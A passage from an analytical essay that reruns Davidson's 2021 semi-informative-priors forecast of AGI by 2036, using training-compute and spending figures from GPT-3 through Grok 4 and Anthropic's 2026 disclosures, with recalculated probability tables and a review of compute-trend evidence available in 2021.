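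The assumptions failed on spending, but the size of the error depends on how the cost of a training run is measured. The $4.6 million figure for GPT-3 was an estimate at cloud rental prices, which cover the provider's chips, buildings, power and profit. An amortised cost is usually lower. It includes energy and a share of the chips' price, based on how much of their working life the run used up. Poleg, in *The price of the frontier*, charts Epoch AI's amortised estimates up to July 2026. By these estimates, the cost of the most expensive run has grown roughly tenfold since GPT-4, to hundreds of millions of dollars.

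To compare like with like, one can price Grok 4 at rental rates too. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, give the formula:

cost = FLOP / (top speed of chip × share achieved × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

At 35% of top speed and $2 an hour, both within the ranges they use, a dollar buys about 6.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, and training Grok 4 would have cost roughly $800 million. The extremes of their ranges give costs from $600 million to $2.8 billion. Even the lowest figure is six times the spending in Davidson's conservative case for 2036, and the $800 million estimate is close to his $1 billion.

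By 2025, spending had therefore almost reached the middle case, but compute had reached only the lowest, because the cases assume 2036 prices and compute prices still had eleven years to fall. Comparing spending alone would make the forecast look worse than it was, since trials are defined by increases in FLOP.

By the same rental figures, most of the error came from the spending assumption. On the steady path to $1 billion, the largest run in July 2025 would have used about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Grok 4 used nearly seventy times as much, because spending was about 31 times as high as on that path and each dollar bought about 2.2 times as much compute as expected. On a logarithmic scale, spending accounts for four fifths of the gap. If Epoch AI's measured price trend is more accurate than the $2-an-hour rental price, spending accounts for nearly all of it.

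### A record that has stood for seventeen months

If training compute had kept growing by a factor of 4 to 5 a year after Grok 4, the largest run by December 2026 would have used between 3.5 × 10²⁷ and 4.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP, far more than any known run.

GPT-5, released in August 2025, was the first sign of a change. Each of OpenAI's earlier flagship models had used far more training compute than the one before, but Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used less than GPT-4.5, released six months earlier. Developers had found that they could gain more from the later stages of training, particularly reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is trained to repeat what scored well. Scaling this stage up to the size of a large pretraining run would have taken OpenAI more time, and it faced pressure from competitors. Epoch AI expected OpenAI to return to larger runs once it had learned how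 to do them.

Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year were trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and some with much less, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (*Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). These include models that were among the most capable in the world at release. McCandlish credits much of the recent improvement to better algorithms and thinks outsiders overestimate Anthropic's compute.

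A figure below 10²⁶ is less than a fifth of Grok 4's and less than a sixth of Davidson's lowest end point. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) notes that, according to Anthropic, the total includes reinforcement learning, so the low figure doesn't result from counting only part of the training.

The word "most" allows for exceptions, and Vladimir Nesov, who has published detailed estimates of model sizes, replied to the post that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Before the disclosure, outsiders had put the biggest runs of 2026 at 10²⁷ FLOP or slightly above. Nesov's working estimate for Fable 5 is now 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which would leave Grok 4 with the record for training compute. Anthropic has also postponed its next large pretraining run until January 2027. Nesov guesses that this run will use about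 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, a quarter of the earlier estimate for it.

If Grok 4 still holds the record, average growth since GPT-3 has dropped from 4.3 to 3.1 times a year. That is still faster than in any of Davidson's cases. Epoch AI's figure of 5 times a year doesn't contradict the lower average, because a pause at the end has little effect on a trend line fitted to six years of models. The pause could be smaller than it appears, since OpenAI and Google haven't made a disclosure like Anthropic's and the leading companies have unreleased models.

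### One large run or all research compute

Davidson would have preferred to count all research compute instead of the largest training run. The choice made little difference until 2025, but it matters now because total compute has kept growing while the size of the largest run has not.

The final training run is a small part of what a company spends on developing a model. Researchers also test ideas at small scale, generate training data and train models that are never released. Denain and Wu estimate that the final runs of released models accounted for 9.6% of the roughly $5 billion that OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024. The share was 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two Chinese companies that published accounts when they went public. The final runs' share of computing operations is probably higher than their share of spending, because experiments leave chips idle more often.

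Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's total computing capacity grew about fourfold a year, from the equivalent of 103,000 H100 chips at the end of 2023 to 1.7 million at the end of 2025. About half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 served customers, a larger share than in 2024, so its research compute grew somewhat less than the total. For 2026 OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute, roughly triple the year before.

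Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Its spending has been quadrupling each year, while OpenAI's has been tripling. Anthropic's training runs are small relative to this spending. At $2 per chip-hour, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $160 million, which Anthropic now spends on compute every day and a half.

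Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that companies have been putting much of this compute into experiments to find out which training methods work before they commit to a long and expensive run. If that explains the pause, the experiments may lead to much larger runs later.

Under Davidson's definition, a trial happens only when somebody develops a system with more compute than anyone has used before. This gives an odd result for these developments. If Grok 4 still holds the record, there have been no compute trials since July 2025, a period in which the leading companies bought more computing power than in all their previous history. Counting total research compute would give many trials for the same months. Because the amount used each year has been growing severalfold annually, most of the research compute ever used dates from the last year or two, and the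 running total grows about as fast as the yearly amount.

It has also become less clear what counts as the compute for a single system. Davidson's rule refers to the compute used to "develop" a system. If that means only the final run, GPT-5 used less than GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably used more once experiments are included. Reinforcement learning belongs in the total on any reading, but it is easy to leave out. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published in December 2026 by Anthropic's chief science officer, gives the company's record on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins. Any measure of pretraining alone will miss growth in reinforcement learning.

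Reinforcement learning also makes cost a poorer guide to FLOP. The model has to generate long attempts at each task, and generating text uses a chip's arithmetic units far less fully than pretraining does. Denain and Wu assume that generation achieves at most about a fifth of the chip's top speed, and often much less. A company that moves money from pretraining to reinforcement learning therefore performs fewer operations per dollar. Davidson's rule excludes the compute that customers use to run a finished model, even when the model spends hours on one problem.

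### Researchers grew much closer to the forecast

The number of researchers, the other input, grew at a rate much closer to the 11% a year that Davidson assumed. The 2025 edition of the survey behind that figure, Stanford University's AI Index, counts about 102,000 AI publications in 2013 and 242,000 in 2023, or 9% growth a year. Only the last three of those years fall after his starting point.

Conference submission counts are more recent and grew faster. NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, received about 9,500 papers in 2020 and about 21,600 in 2025, an increase of 18% a year. Both measures count papers, and the number of papers per researcher may have changed, particularly now that AI tools help people write them.

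Staff numbers at the leading laboratories rose far more quickly. Based on press reports, OpenAI's workforce has grown by a factor of about 1.7 a year and Anthropic's by a factor of about 3. But these companies employ thousands of people in a field that publishes hundreds of thousands of papers a year, and their totals include sales and support staff. They have also hired many people who were already AI researchers elsewhere, which doesn't enlarge the field. Someone who thinks only frontier laboratories matter for AGI could use the higher rates, but would have to measure research effort before 2020 in the same way.

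A higher growth rate also affects the forecast slowly, because a trial is a 1% rise in all the researcher-years ever spent on AI. After decades of 11% growth, that total is about ten times the current year's effort. If the number of researchers started growing at 18% a year at the end of 2020, the total would grow by a factor of 2.10 by the end of 2026, or 13% a year on average, compared with a factor of 1.87 at the old rate. Those six years would contain about 17.7 trials, in units of one ordinary year of research, compared with 14.9 under Davidson's assumption. Even 30% growth in the number of researchers would raise the total by only 18% a year on average.

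The researcher rule needs at most a modest correction, unless AI systems count as researchers. McCandlish says AI is starting to take over research on algorithms. Davidson's sources count people and papers, so they would leave out this work, and there is no agreed way to convert it into researcher-years.

### Limits before 2030

Longer runs supplied a third of the growth in compute, and they can't keep getting longer. The chips and algorithms a developer starts with are soon out of date, so a competitor who starts later with better ones can overtake a run that goes on too long. Epoch AI estimates the point at which this happens. If better hardware and algorithms together improve a run at a continuous rate g, then a run of length L that must finish on a given date achieves effective compute proportional to

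L × e^(−gL)

The best length for a training run is 1/g, where g is the combined annual growth rate of algorithmic and hardware progress. Algorithms improve about 3 times a year and hardware 1.35 times, so g is the natural logarithm of 3 × 1.35, or 1.4, and the best length is 1/1.4 years, or 8.6 months. Runs have become about 1.4 times longer each year since 2020 and were on course to reach this limit around 2027. Once they stop lengthening, growth in training compute would fall from 4 to 5 times a year to between 2.9 and 3.6 times, unless developers add chips faster to compensate.

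*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of the leading AI supercomputers had doubled every nine months, a 2.5-fold increase each year. According to *Largest AI Data Center*, the capacity of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, a 3.3-fold increase each year. Both rates describe growth in the machines. The compute used in a training run also grows when a developer uses the same machine for longer.

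These machines make a training run the size of Davidson's middle case, 6.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, feasible. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that the largest site in December 2025 could perform over twenty runs the size of GPT-4 each month. Lee expected another site, Colossus 2, to have more than double that capacity by the end of 2026. At forty GPT-4-sized runs a month, Davidson's run would take about eight months. Lee also expected a Microsoft site in Wisconsin to manage over 225 a month by the end of 2027, which would cut the time to six weeks.

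The $100 billion case is much further off. The Wisconsin site would take twelve years to complete a run of 6.5 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Finishing in nine months would require sixteen times its capacity, at one site or several linked together. If capacity doubles every seven months, a large enough site could exist by about April 2030, after four doublings.

Money is likely to be a tighter limit. If computation keeps getting cheaper at the measured rate, that run would cost over $200 billion at 2030 rental prices, around six times what Anthropic now spends on compute in a year. The middle case would cost less than $7 billion at today's prices. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) takes Anthropic's recent expansion as evidence that finance probably won't stop growth in the near term, but notes that the largest laboratories are planning to spend far more on projects than they earn. Laboratories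 can also increase their compute for a while by taking a larger share of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only about 10% to 15% of them at the end of 2025, so even taking every chip would multiply its compute by less than ten.

When training runs reach Davidson's levels depends on whether the pause since Grok 4 is real and how fast growth resumes. The middle and right-hand columns assume that the record is still 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP at the end of 2026.

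| Level assumed for 2036 | No pause after Grok 4, growth of 4–5 times a year | Pause, then 4–5 times a year | Pause, then 2.5 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP ($100 million) | Autumn 2025 | Early 2027 | Spring 2027 |
| 6.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP ($1 billion) | First half of 2027 | Second half of 2028 | Autumn 2029 |
| 6.5 × 10²⁹ FLOP ($100 billion) | Around 2030 | 2031 or early 2032 | Late 2034 |

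The left-hand column is already out of date unless some company has a very large undisclosed run. The right-hand column uses the growth rate from Davidson's most aggressive case, which is about half the rate before the pause. Even at that rate, runs reach the $1 billion level, on which he based the 8%, seven years early. Runs would stay below the $100 billion level until the end of 2036 only if growth averaged less than about twofold a year for the next ten years.

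## Running the 2021 model again with the growth that occurred

Updating the 2021 forecast for compute requires changing only one input, D, the number of factors of ten by which the compute used in the largest training run grows between 2020 and the end of 2036. Davidson's starting probability, rules and weights stay the same, so any difference in the result comes from the growth in compute. The figures below are new calculations with his formula, except where they are attributed to him.

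For the rule that anchors compute to research, the formula becomes very short:

chance of AGI by 2036 = D / (45 + D)

The 45 factors of ten are the sum of 27.3 from the 299 imaginary failures, each equivalent to a 23% rise in compute, and 17.7 from the growth in compute between 1956 and 2020.

The short formula gives 6.9% for the $100 million case (D = 3.34) and 12% for the $100 billion case (D = 6.34), the same as the full calculation.

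This rule responds slowly to growth in compute. Each tenfold rise after 2020 adds about 2 percentage points to the chance of AGI (from 2.2 for the first down to 1.6 for the eighth). The chance would reach 50% only at D = 45, a training run of 3 × 10⁶⁸ FLOP. A run of 10⁴¹ FLOP, Cotra's estimate of the compute evolution used, would bring it to only 28%. The rule is therefore too cautious for anyone who thinks that repeating evolution would probably be enough to produce AGI, however fast compute grows.

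### The forecast under five paths of growth

D had already reached 3.2 by the time xAI released Grok 4. Its value in 2036 depends on what happens over the next ten years, so it makes sense to try several values.

| D | What it would take | Research anchor | Lifetime | Evolution | Log-uniform | Whole forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2 | No run larger than Grok 4's before 2037 | 7% | 8% | 13% | 14% | 6.5% |
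| 4.3 | Davidson's $1 billion case | 9% | 11% | 16% | 19% | 7.4% |
| 6.3 | Davidson's $100 billion case | 12% | 15% | 22% | 28% | 8.8% |
| 7.5 | Fast growth to 2030, then slower | 14% | 17% | 25% | 34% | 9.6% |
| 10.4 | Growth of 4 to 5 times a year until 2036 | 19% | 22% | 32% | 47% | 11.3% |

The last column uses the same adjusted weights as the 8% forecast, so the log-uniform method doesn't count towards it.

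D = 7.5 is a reasonable choice for someone who wants to make a generous assumption about compute. Training runs would reach it if their compute grew by a factor of 4.5 a year until the end of 2030 and about 1.5 a year after that. If Grok 4 still holds the record for training compute at the end of 2026, growth by a factor of 2.7 a year for ten years would also reach it. At the prices Davidson expected for 2036, though, such a run would cost about $1.5 trillion, roughly fifteen times his most expensive case.

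The last row extends the rate that Epoch AI recommended in 2024 as a baseline for future growth. It is useful only as an upper limit, because even after a hundredfold fall in prices, the training run would cost about a quadrillion dollars, several times what the world produces in a year.

Replacing Davidson's $1 billion case with D = 7.5 therefore raises the forecast chance of AGI from 7.4% to 9.6%, even though the largest run in 2036 would be about 1,500 times bigger than the one he assumed. If the only fault in the 2021 forecast was its estimate of future compute, that fault made the forecast too low by roughly two percentage points.

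Most of that small increase, 1.6 of the 2.2 points, comes from the evolution rule, because its late start-time leaves it with few past failures. The research anchor contributes 0.2 points, because it has only 4% of the adjusted weight.

Unless the model itself changes, its weights also cap the forecast at 32%, however fast training compute grows. If compute grew without limit before 2036, all three compute rules in the forecast would give AGI a probability of 100%. Those rules have 28% of the adjusted weight between them, and the calendar and researcher rules would add their usual 3.4 points.

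Davidson's range of 1% to 18% moves even less. The low end gives compute no weight at all, so it stays where it was. The high end already assumes $100 billion of spending, and with D = 7.5 it becomes 19%. (To reproduce the 18% by hand, use the 16% growth in researchers from the report's main table. The appendix has 11%, which gives 17%.)

Faster growth in the number of researchers has an effect of similar size. If that number grew by 18% a year from the end of 2020, the rate at which NeurIPS submissions rose, the researcher rule would give 10.5% instead of 8%, and the overall forecast would rise by 0.6 percentage points. At 30% a year, the rule would give 15% and the forecast would rise by 1.8 points.

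The 30% growth rate applies to the number of researchers. Applying it to all the research ever done, which grows more slowly, would wrongly give an increase of 2.6 points instead of 1.8. With D = 7.5 and the number of researchers growing at 30%, the forecast is 11.4%.

### After five more years without AGI

These results are what Davidson's model would have produced in 2021 if he had known about the growth to come. A forecast from the model today would also have to account for the years that have since passed without AGI. Davidson's own figure of 4.6% assumes no AGI by the end of 2025, and he meant it for readers who thought the state of the art ruled out AGI for the next five years.

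If no system that existed at the end of 2025 met his definition, the growth up to then counts as failed trials. For each rule, it stays in the denominator but drops out of the numerator. Growth up to Grok 4 accounts for 3.2 of the 7.5 factors of ten in the fast-growth case, leaving 4.3. The research anchor therefore falls from 7.5/52.5, or 14%, to 4.3/52.5, or 8%.

The weights have to change too, since the rules that most expected AGI by 2025 lose some credibility. Here is the result with D = 7.5:

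| Rule | Weight at the end of 2025 | Chance of AGI, 2026–2036 | Percentage points added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | 33.6% | 2.9% | 1.0 |
| Researchers | 26.3% | 5.5% | 1.4 |
| Compute, research anchor | 3.9% | 8.2% | 0.3 |
| Compute, lifetime | 6.4% | 9.9% | 0.6 |
| Compute, evolution | 16.1% | 14.3% | 2.3 |
| AGI impossible | 13.8% | 0% | 0 |
| **Total** | **100%** | | **5.7** |

Comparing this with Davidson's $1 billion case under the same condition shows the effect of the surge in compute. If compute had grown steadily towards that level, the hand calculation would give 5.0%. Davidson's 4.6% is slightly lower, probably because his calculator puts more of the growth in the early years. Epoch AI's explainer gives a chance of about 6% before 2030 from the same model, which also suggests early growth. Either way, the surge in training compute since 2020, with more growth to come,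 adds only about one percentage point to the model's forecast.

An early surge in training compute can even lower the model's forecast. Suppose the largest run in 2036 costs $100 billion, as in Davidson's aggressive case. If compute had grown towards that level at a steady rate, the chance of AGI after 2025 would be 5.9%. With the growth that occurred, it is 4.9%, because more of the trials have already failed. A critic who cites Grok 4's size as a reason to raise the forecast is relying either on growth after 2025, which is still uncertain, or on what the larger models can do, which is evidence that the prior leaves out.

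Under the log-uniform method, the chance that the next tenfold increase in compute produces AGI rose from 4.5% in 2020 to 5.2% after Grok 4, but under the research anchor it fell from 2.2% to 2.0%.

Another year makes little difference. If nobody has AGI by the end of 2026 and Grok 4 still holds the record for training compute, the 5.7% falls to 5.4%.

Forecasts that assume different periods without AGI are easy to mix up. A commenter on *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI timelines (Open Philanthropy)*, Davidson's Effective Altruism Forum post about his work, thought he had dismissed Laplace's plain rule too quickly. For someone who rules out AGI until 2028, the commenter calculated, the plain rule gives about 10% by 2036, close to Davidson's 8%. The exact formula gives 8/81, or 9.9%. Davidson replied that his 8% ruled out AGI only until the end of 2020. Under the commenter's condition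 it would be about 4%, less than half of what the plain rule gives.

### The settings that matter more

Several of Davidson's other choices affect the forecast as much as the error in compute did. Each row of this table changes one setting and leaves the rest alone.

| Setting | $1 billion case | D = 7.5 | D = 7.5, no AGI by 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson's central settings | 7.4% | 9.6% | 5.7% |
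| First-trial probability of 1/1000 | 4.8% | 6.6% | 3.7% |
| First-trial probability of 1/100 | 10.2% | 13.0% | 7.8% |
| Half a virtual success | 6.5% | 8.3% | 4.7% |
| Calendar and researcher rules start in 2000 | 8.1% | 10.1% | 6.1% |
| Lifetime rule starts at 10²¹ FLOP | 9.8% | 12.5% | 6.7% |
| Compute rules start with 60% of the weight | 9.7% | 14.1% | 8.0% |
| All compute weight on the log-uniform method | 9.6% | 14.3% | 9.0% |

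Moving the first-trial probability to either end of Davidson's range changes the forecast by about three points, more than the correction for compute does. Measurements of training runs can't show which value is right. Epoch AI considered the reference classes behind this probability to be among the most important parts of the framework, along with the upward adjustments for research and compute.

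The central value of 1/300 may be too low. The same commenter suspected Davidson of counting the failures twice. Davidson starts from a low probability because AGI is "highly ambitious", but perhaps we know that it is ambitious only because sixty-five years of research haven't produced it. If so, the failures lower the forecast twice, first by lowering the first-trial probability and then as failed trials. In his reply on *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI timelines (Open Philanthropy)*, Davidson said that people in 1956 could already have called AGI highly ambitious, since it would automate nearly all work. He had also struggled to find reference classes that supported anything above 1/50. But he accepted that knowing about the failure might have made his range too conservative. A reader persuaded by the commenter's objection could use 1/100 and get 13%.

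Start-times have little effect on the calendar and researcher rules but matter much more for compute. The evolution rule leaves out runs below 10²¹ FLOP as too small to produce AGI, while the lifetime rule counts them as failures. Davidson doesn't pair the lifetime hypothesis with the late start, partly because he considers the hypothesis aggressive and the late start conservative.

If smaller runs had no chance, however, it is hard to see why they should count as failures under one hypothesis but not the other. If the lifetime rule starts late, its first trial is only three orders of magnitude below its halfway point of 10²⁴ FLOP. With D = 7.5, it would then give a 58% chance of AGI by 2036 instead of 17%, and the whole forecast would rise to 12.5%. Although the lifetime rule has only a tenth of the starting weight, starting it late changes the forecast more than correcting the entire error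 in projected compute.

A lifetime rule with a late start would have put the chance of AGI by the end of 2025 at 37%. AGI did not arrive by then, so the rule loses credibility, which reverses some of that increase and brings the forecast back down to 6.7%.

Changing the weights is the most direct way to make the model respond more to compute. Doubling the starting weight of the compute rules to 60%, and halving the weights for calendar years and researchers, gives a probability of 14%. Someone who trusted only Davidson's three compute rules, and was sure AGI was possible, would get 22%. The same person would have got 14% with his original case of $1 billion in spending, so the low spending assumption caused a larger error in that forecast than in Davidson's.

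Making an individual rule steeper can leave the whole forecast almost unchanged. If a doubling of compute counted as much as a doubling of research, instead of a fifth as much, the research anchor would give 24% instead of 14% with D = 7.5, but the whole forecast would stay at 9.6%. A steeper rule also assigns a higher probability to AGI arriving during the enormous growth in compute before 2020, so it loses most of its weight when the model updates on the fact that AGI did not arrive. The rule's starting weight of 5% is not the only reason the forecast changes so little. If the research anchor started with the full 30% that Davidson gives to compute, the forecast would be 7.2% with his conversion rate and 7.1% with the steeper one.

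Davidson's post on the forum contains an extreme case of the same effect. It puts 20% on AGI being impossible and 80% on Laplace's plain rule. By 2020 the plain rule has predicted so badly that nearly all the weight is on impossibility, and the chance of AGI by 2036 is below 2%. Lowering the first-trial probability from 1/2 to 1/100 raises the forecast to 6.3%. A critic therefore can't get a higher forecast just by making every rule more optimistic. The optimism has to apply to compute levels that nobody had reached by 2020, as it does with a late start-time or the log-uniform method.

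Later evidence doesn't favour the steeper conversion in any case. In 2024 Epoch AI attributed about two thirds of the improvement in language models over the previous decade to increases in scale. Compute was doubling a little over twice a year, so the remaining third was equivalent to about one more doubling a year. Total research, growing at 11% a year, takes 6.6 years to double, so one doubling of research is worth about seven doublings of compute. Using that ratio lowers the research anchor's 14% to 12%. The calculation is rough, because it credits everything apart from scale to research, but it suggests that scaling could produce rapid progress even if each doubling of compute had a low value, because compute doubled far more often than research did.

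### Percentage or absolute increases

All of these versions count percentage increases. An increase in training compute from 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP counts as much as one from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁷, although it adds ten billion times as many operations. A critic may think this is the real reason the forecast responds so weakly, and may ask why the growth from GPT-3 to Grok 4, a factor of about 1,700, should count for less than a fifth as much as the growth before GPT-3.

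Davidson considered an alternative for research in which each researcher-year has the same unknown chance of producing AGI. His first objection is that this fits the economics badly. In the growth model behind his researcher rule, past progress would have to make new research easier by exactly the right amount (an exponent φ of 1), and there is no evidence for that. If φ is not 1, each absolute gain in technology would need to have the same chance of producing AGI. Successive 1% improvements would then be increasingly likely to produce it, but he sees no sign that impressive breakthroughs become more frequent in this way.

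Davidson also objects to the rule's predictions. Because it concentrates the probability in a few decades, it can make AGI more likely after fifty years of research than after thirty or seventy, which he thinks is unreasonable for someone deeply uncertain about AGI's difficulty. The rule also never becomes pessimistic after repeated failure, because each new year of research is about as large, relative to everything before it, as the last. If the number of researchers kept growing at 11% a year, the rule would give AGI about a 10% chance of arriving in the next year, even after a thousand years of failure.

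Davidson assumes that a typical field has a 25% chance of success within a century. If that field's workforce grows at 4.3% a year, and AI began in 1956 at the same size but grew at 11%, counting single researcher-years gives a 73% chance of AGI by 2036. If the 25% instead applies to a field that grows as fast as AI, the chance falls to 3%. Under Davidson's percentage rule, the same change lowers the forecast from 8% to 4%. Both methods depend on an assumption about the typical field's growth that nobody can check, but when counting single researcher-years, a modest disagreement about that growth changes the forecast from probable to very unlikely.

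With compute the problem is worse. Let V be the amount of compute at which AGI becomes as likely as not. If every operation has the same unknown chance of success, the formula for the chance of no AGI by the time the largest run reaches C is

V / (V + C)

If V is 10²⁴ FLOP, the lifetime estimate, then given that GPT-3 wasn't AGI, the chance that nobody would have AGI by the time of Grok 4 was about 0.3%, so the rule with that V was almost certainly wrong. If V is 10⁴¹ FLOP, the evolution estimate, the chance of AGI by 2036 is one in ten billion, even with D = 7.5. The formula gives a middling answer only if the largest run is within about a factor of ten of V. Its answer therefore depends almost entirely on the forecaster's guess about V and very little on growth in compute.

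So Davidson is right to reject absolute increases with a single value of V, but his argument doesn't show that the rule of succession is the best way to count percentage increases. Someone might think that every operation counts equally but have no idea where V lies between 10²¹ and 10⁴¹ FLOP. If they spread their belief evenly over those twenty factors of ten, the abrupt curves average to almost a straight line, with about the same probability for each tenfold increase. Setting aside 20% for the possibility that even 10⁴¹ FLOP isn't enough then gives Davidson's log-uniform method.

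Absolute counting, combined with uncertainty about how much compute AGI needs, therefore leads back to percentages. However, it leads to the version that gives 34% with D = 7.5, not to the rules of succession that give between 14% and 25%. The results differ because the log-uniform method has an upper limit: it assumes that AGI will probably arrive before compute reaches 10⁴¹ FLOP. A rule of succession can't easily use such a limit because its probabilities have a long tail. Davidson shows that if the count starts at 10²⁰ FLOP and the rule must give a 90% chance of AGI by 10⁴⁰, it has to put more than half of the probability below 10²³, a level that GPT-3 had already passed.

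Davidson recommends a log-uniform distribution to anyone who is confident of an upper limit, but he gave it no weight in his own 8% estimate. Whether it deserved any weight depends on how much one trusts the evolution estimate. Putting all of the compute weight on the log-uniform distribution gives 14% by 2036 with D = 7.5. After a further five years without AGI, that falls to 9%, slightly above the 8% he published in 2021.

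## What could be known in 2021 about future compute

By 2025 the largest training run had nearly reached Davidson's lowest level of compute for 2036, and spending had nearly reached his middle level. Whether his assumptions were reasonable depends on what a careful person could have predicted in March 2021, when GPT-3 was still the largest known run and ChatGPT's release was twenty months away.

Davidson thought it conservative to assume that the most expensive training run of 2036 would cost $100 million, because spending on the largest runs had risen more than tenfold every two years between 2012 and 2018, and GPT-3 was already within about one and a half orders of magnitude of that. (At $4.6 million, it was about 1.3 orders of magnitude below.) If the 2012–2018 trend had resumed in mid-2020, spending would have passed $100 million in early 2023, $1 billion in early 2025 and $100 billion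 in early 2029.

The label was therefore fair, since Davidson expected the real figure to be higher. It is less clear why a deliberately low figure should get as much weight as the $100 billion, or "very slightly more", as he writes in one place. The $1 billion behind the final 8% is also on the low side. On a logarithmic scale, it is a third of the way from $100 million to $100 billion, and the midpoint is $3.2 billion. Using the midpoint would have raised the result only from 7.4% to 7.7%.

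Davidson also had reason to doubt the high figure, because he thought companies would spend $100 billion on a training run only if earlier, cheaper runs had produced something valuable. The isolated person in his thought experiment never learns whether they did, but forecasting compute sixteen years ahead requires guessing what AI will be able to do.

### A fast trend that had stalled

The best-known evidence on compute was OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018). It found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown roughly tenfold a year and 300,000-fold in all. From 1959 to 2012 it had doubled only about every two years. OpenAI attributed most of the faster growth to researchers who kept finding ways to use more chips at once and were willing to pay for them.

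OpenAI thought the trend in training compute could last several more years. The hardware for the largest runs cost less than $10 million to buy, while the world spent a trillion dollars a year on hardware. OpenAI thought it would be a mistake to be confident that the trend would end soon, but said it was very uncertain about the future.

AI Impacts published two replies, both less optimistic about the trend. In *Interpreting AI compute trends*, Carey (2018) calculated how long anyone could afford to continue it. The compute used in the largest run was growing tenfold a year, while the price of compute fell tenfold every 4 to 12 years, so by Carey's figures the cost of the largest run rose tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. The largest run at the time, for DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo Zero, had cost about $10 million including preliminary experiments.

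Carey assumed that a company could spend at most $20 billion on one experiment, about as much as Amazon or Google spent on research in a year. For the US government the limit was $200 billion, or 1% of GDP, the share it had once spent on the Manhattan Project. The time left is then

years left = log₁₀(spending limit / current cost) × years per tenfold rise in cost

A company could spend at most 2,000 times the current cost, or 3.3 orders of magnitude more, so the trend could last another 3.7 to 4.6 years. The government could sustain it for about 5 to 6 years, and a thousandfold improvement in specialised chips would add another 3 or 4 years. Greg Brockman of OpenAI had told a congressional committee that he expected five more years of growth with existing hardware technology, which Carey considered a bold prediction.

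Carey's limits show when the trend had to end, though it could easily have ended sooner. They aren't a forecast of spending in 2036. But $100 million is only one two-hundredth of what Carey thought a company could afford, so the limits give no reason to expect spending to stop rising at that level.

Garfinkel's *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*, the other reply, used the same data to argue for pessimism about AI progress. If compute had been growing faster than people realised, each increase must have achieved less than they thought, and the growth would reach its limits sooner. In other fields, such as drug development, researchers usually see fast-rising inputs as a bad sign for future progress. The argument concerns how strongly AI progress responds to compute, and it explains why someone could know about the trend in 2021 and still not expect AGI much sooner. Garfinkel later reviewed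 a draft of Davidson's report.

By then the trend had already stalled. Carey estimated that AlphaGo Zero, from October 2017, used 1,860 petaflop/s-days, or about 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP. (One petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations per second for a day, or 8.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.) GPT-3 appeared two years and seven months later and used less than twice as much. If compute had kept doubling every 3.4 months, it would have grown more than 500-fold in that time.

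Some forecasters had already relied on the trend and been wrong. Users of Metaculus, a public forecasting site, gave a 70% chance that somebody would train an AI with 6 × 10²³ operations before the end of 2019 (*Will an AI be trained using an Avogadro's number of operations*, 2019). Nobody did, and GPT-3 used only half that many the following year.

Spending may even have fallen. At Google's public cloud prices, the final training run of DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero in 2017 would have cost $35 million, over seven times the $4.6 million that GPT-3 would have cost at cloud prices three years later. Carey guessed, however, that Google's own cost for AlphaGo Zero was nearer $3 million. Three years without growth are a good reason to forecast low spending, but Davidson's figure of $100 million for 2036 is only about three times the cloud price of AlphaGo Zero's run.

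### Why companies might pay for larger runs

In January 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, which Davidson cites. They measured how well language models of many sizes predicted text. The loss, or prediction error, fell along a smooth curve as training compute increased:

loss ∝ compute^(−0.05)

Each tenfold increase in compute reduced the loss by about 11%, as long as the model and its training data were the right size for the compute. A company considering a much larger run could now estimate beforehand how well the model would predict text, but not what it would be able to do or how much money it would earn.

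GPT-3 followed in May 2020 and extended the curve by about two more orders of magnitude, with only small deviations. It could perform many tasks after seeing a few examples. *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay Gwern Branwen wrote the same year, argued that larger networks trained on more data would keep becoming more general, and that GPT-3 had been cheap compared with large scientific projects. Branwen also thought most leading laboratories outside OpenAI did not believe this.

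A reader in March 2021 could interpret that disagreement in two ways. Perhaps spending was low because few companies believed in scaling, in which case it could jump as soon as they changed their minds. Or perhaps companies much richer than OpenAI had seen the same curve and decided that a slightly lower loss wasn't worth hundreds of millions of dollars. No company had yet shown that a large language model could earn back the cost of a $100 million training run.

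### Cotra's spending path

Cotra's 2020 draft, the source of Davidson's $100 billion figure, forecast spending for the whole period. Hadshar (2023) quotes the reasoning at length in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*. Cotra expected the most expensive training run to cost $1 billion by 2025 and $100 billion by 2040. After that, spending would approach a limit of 1% of the largest country's GDP and then grow with the economy, at about 3% a year.

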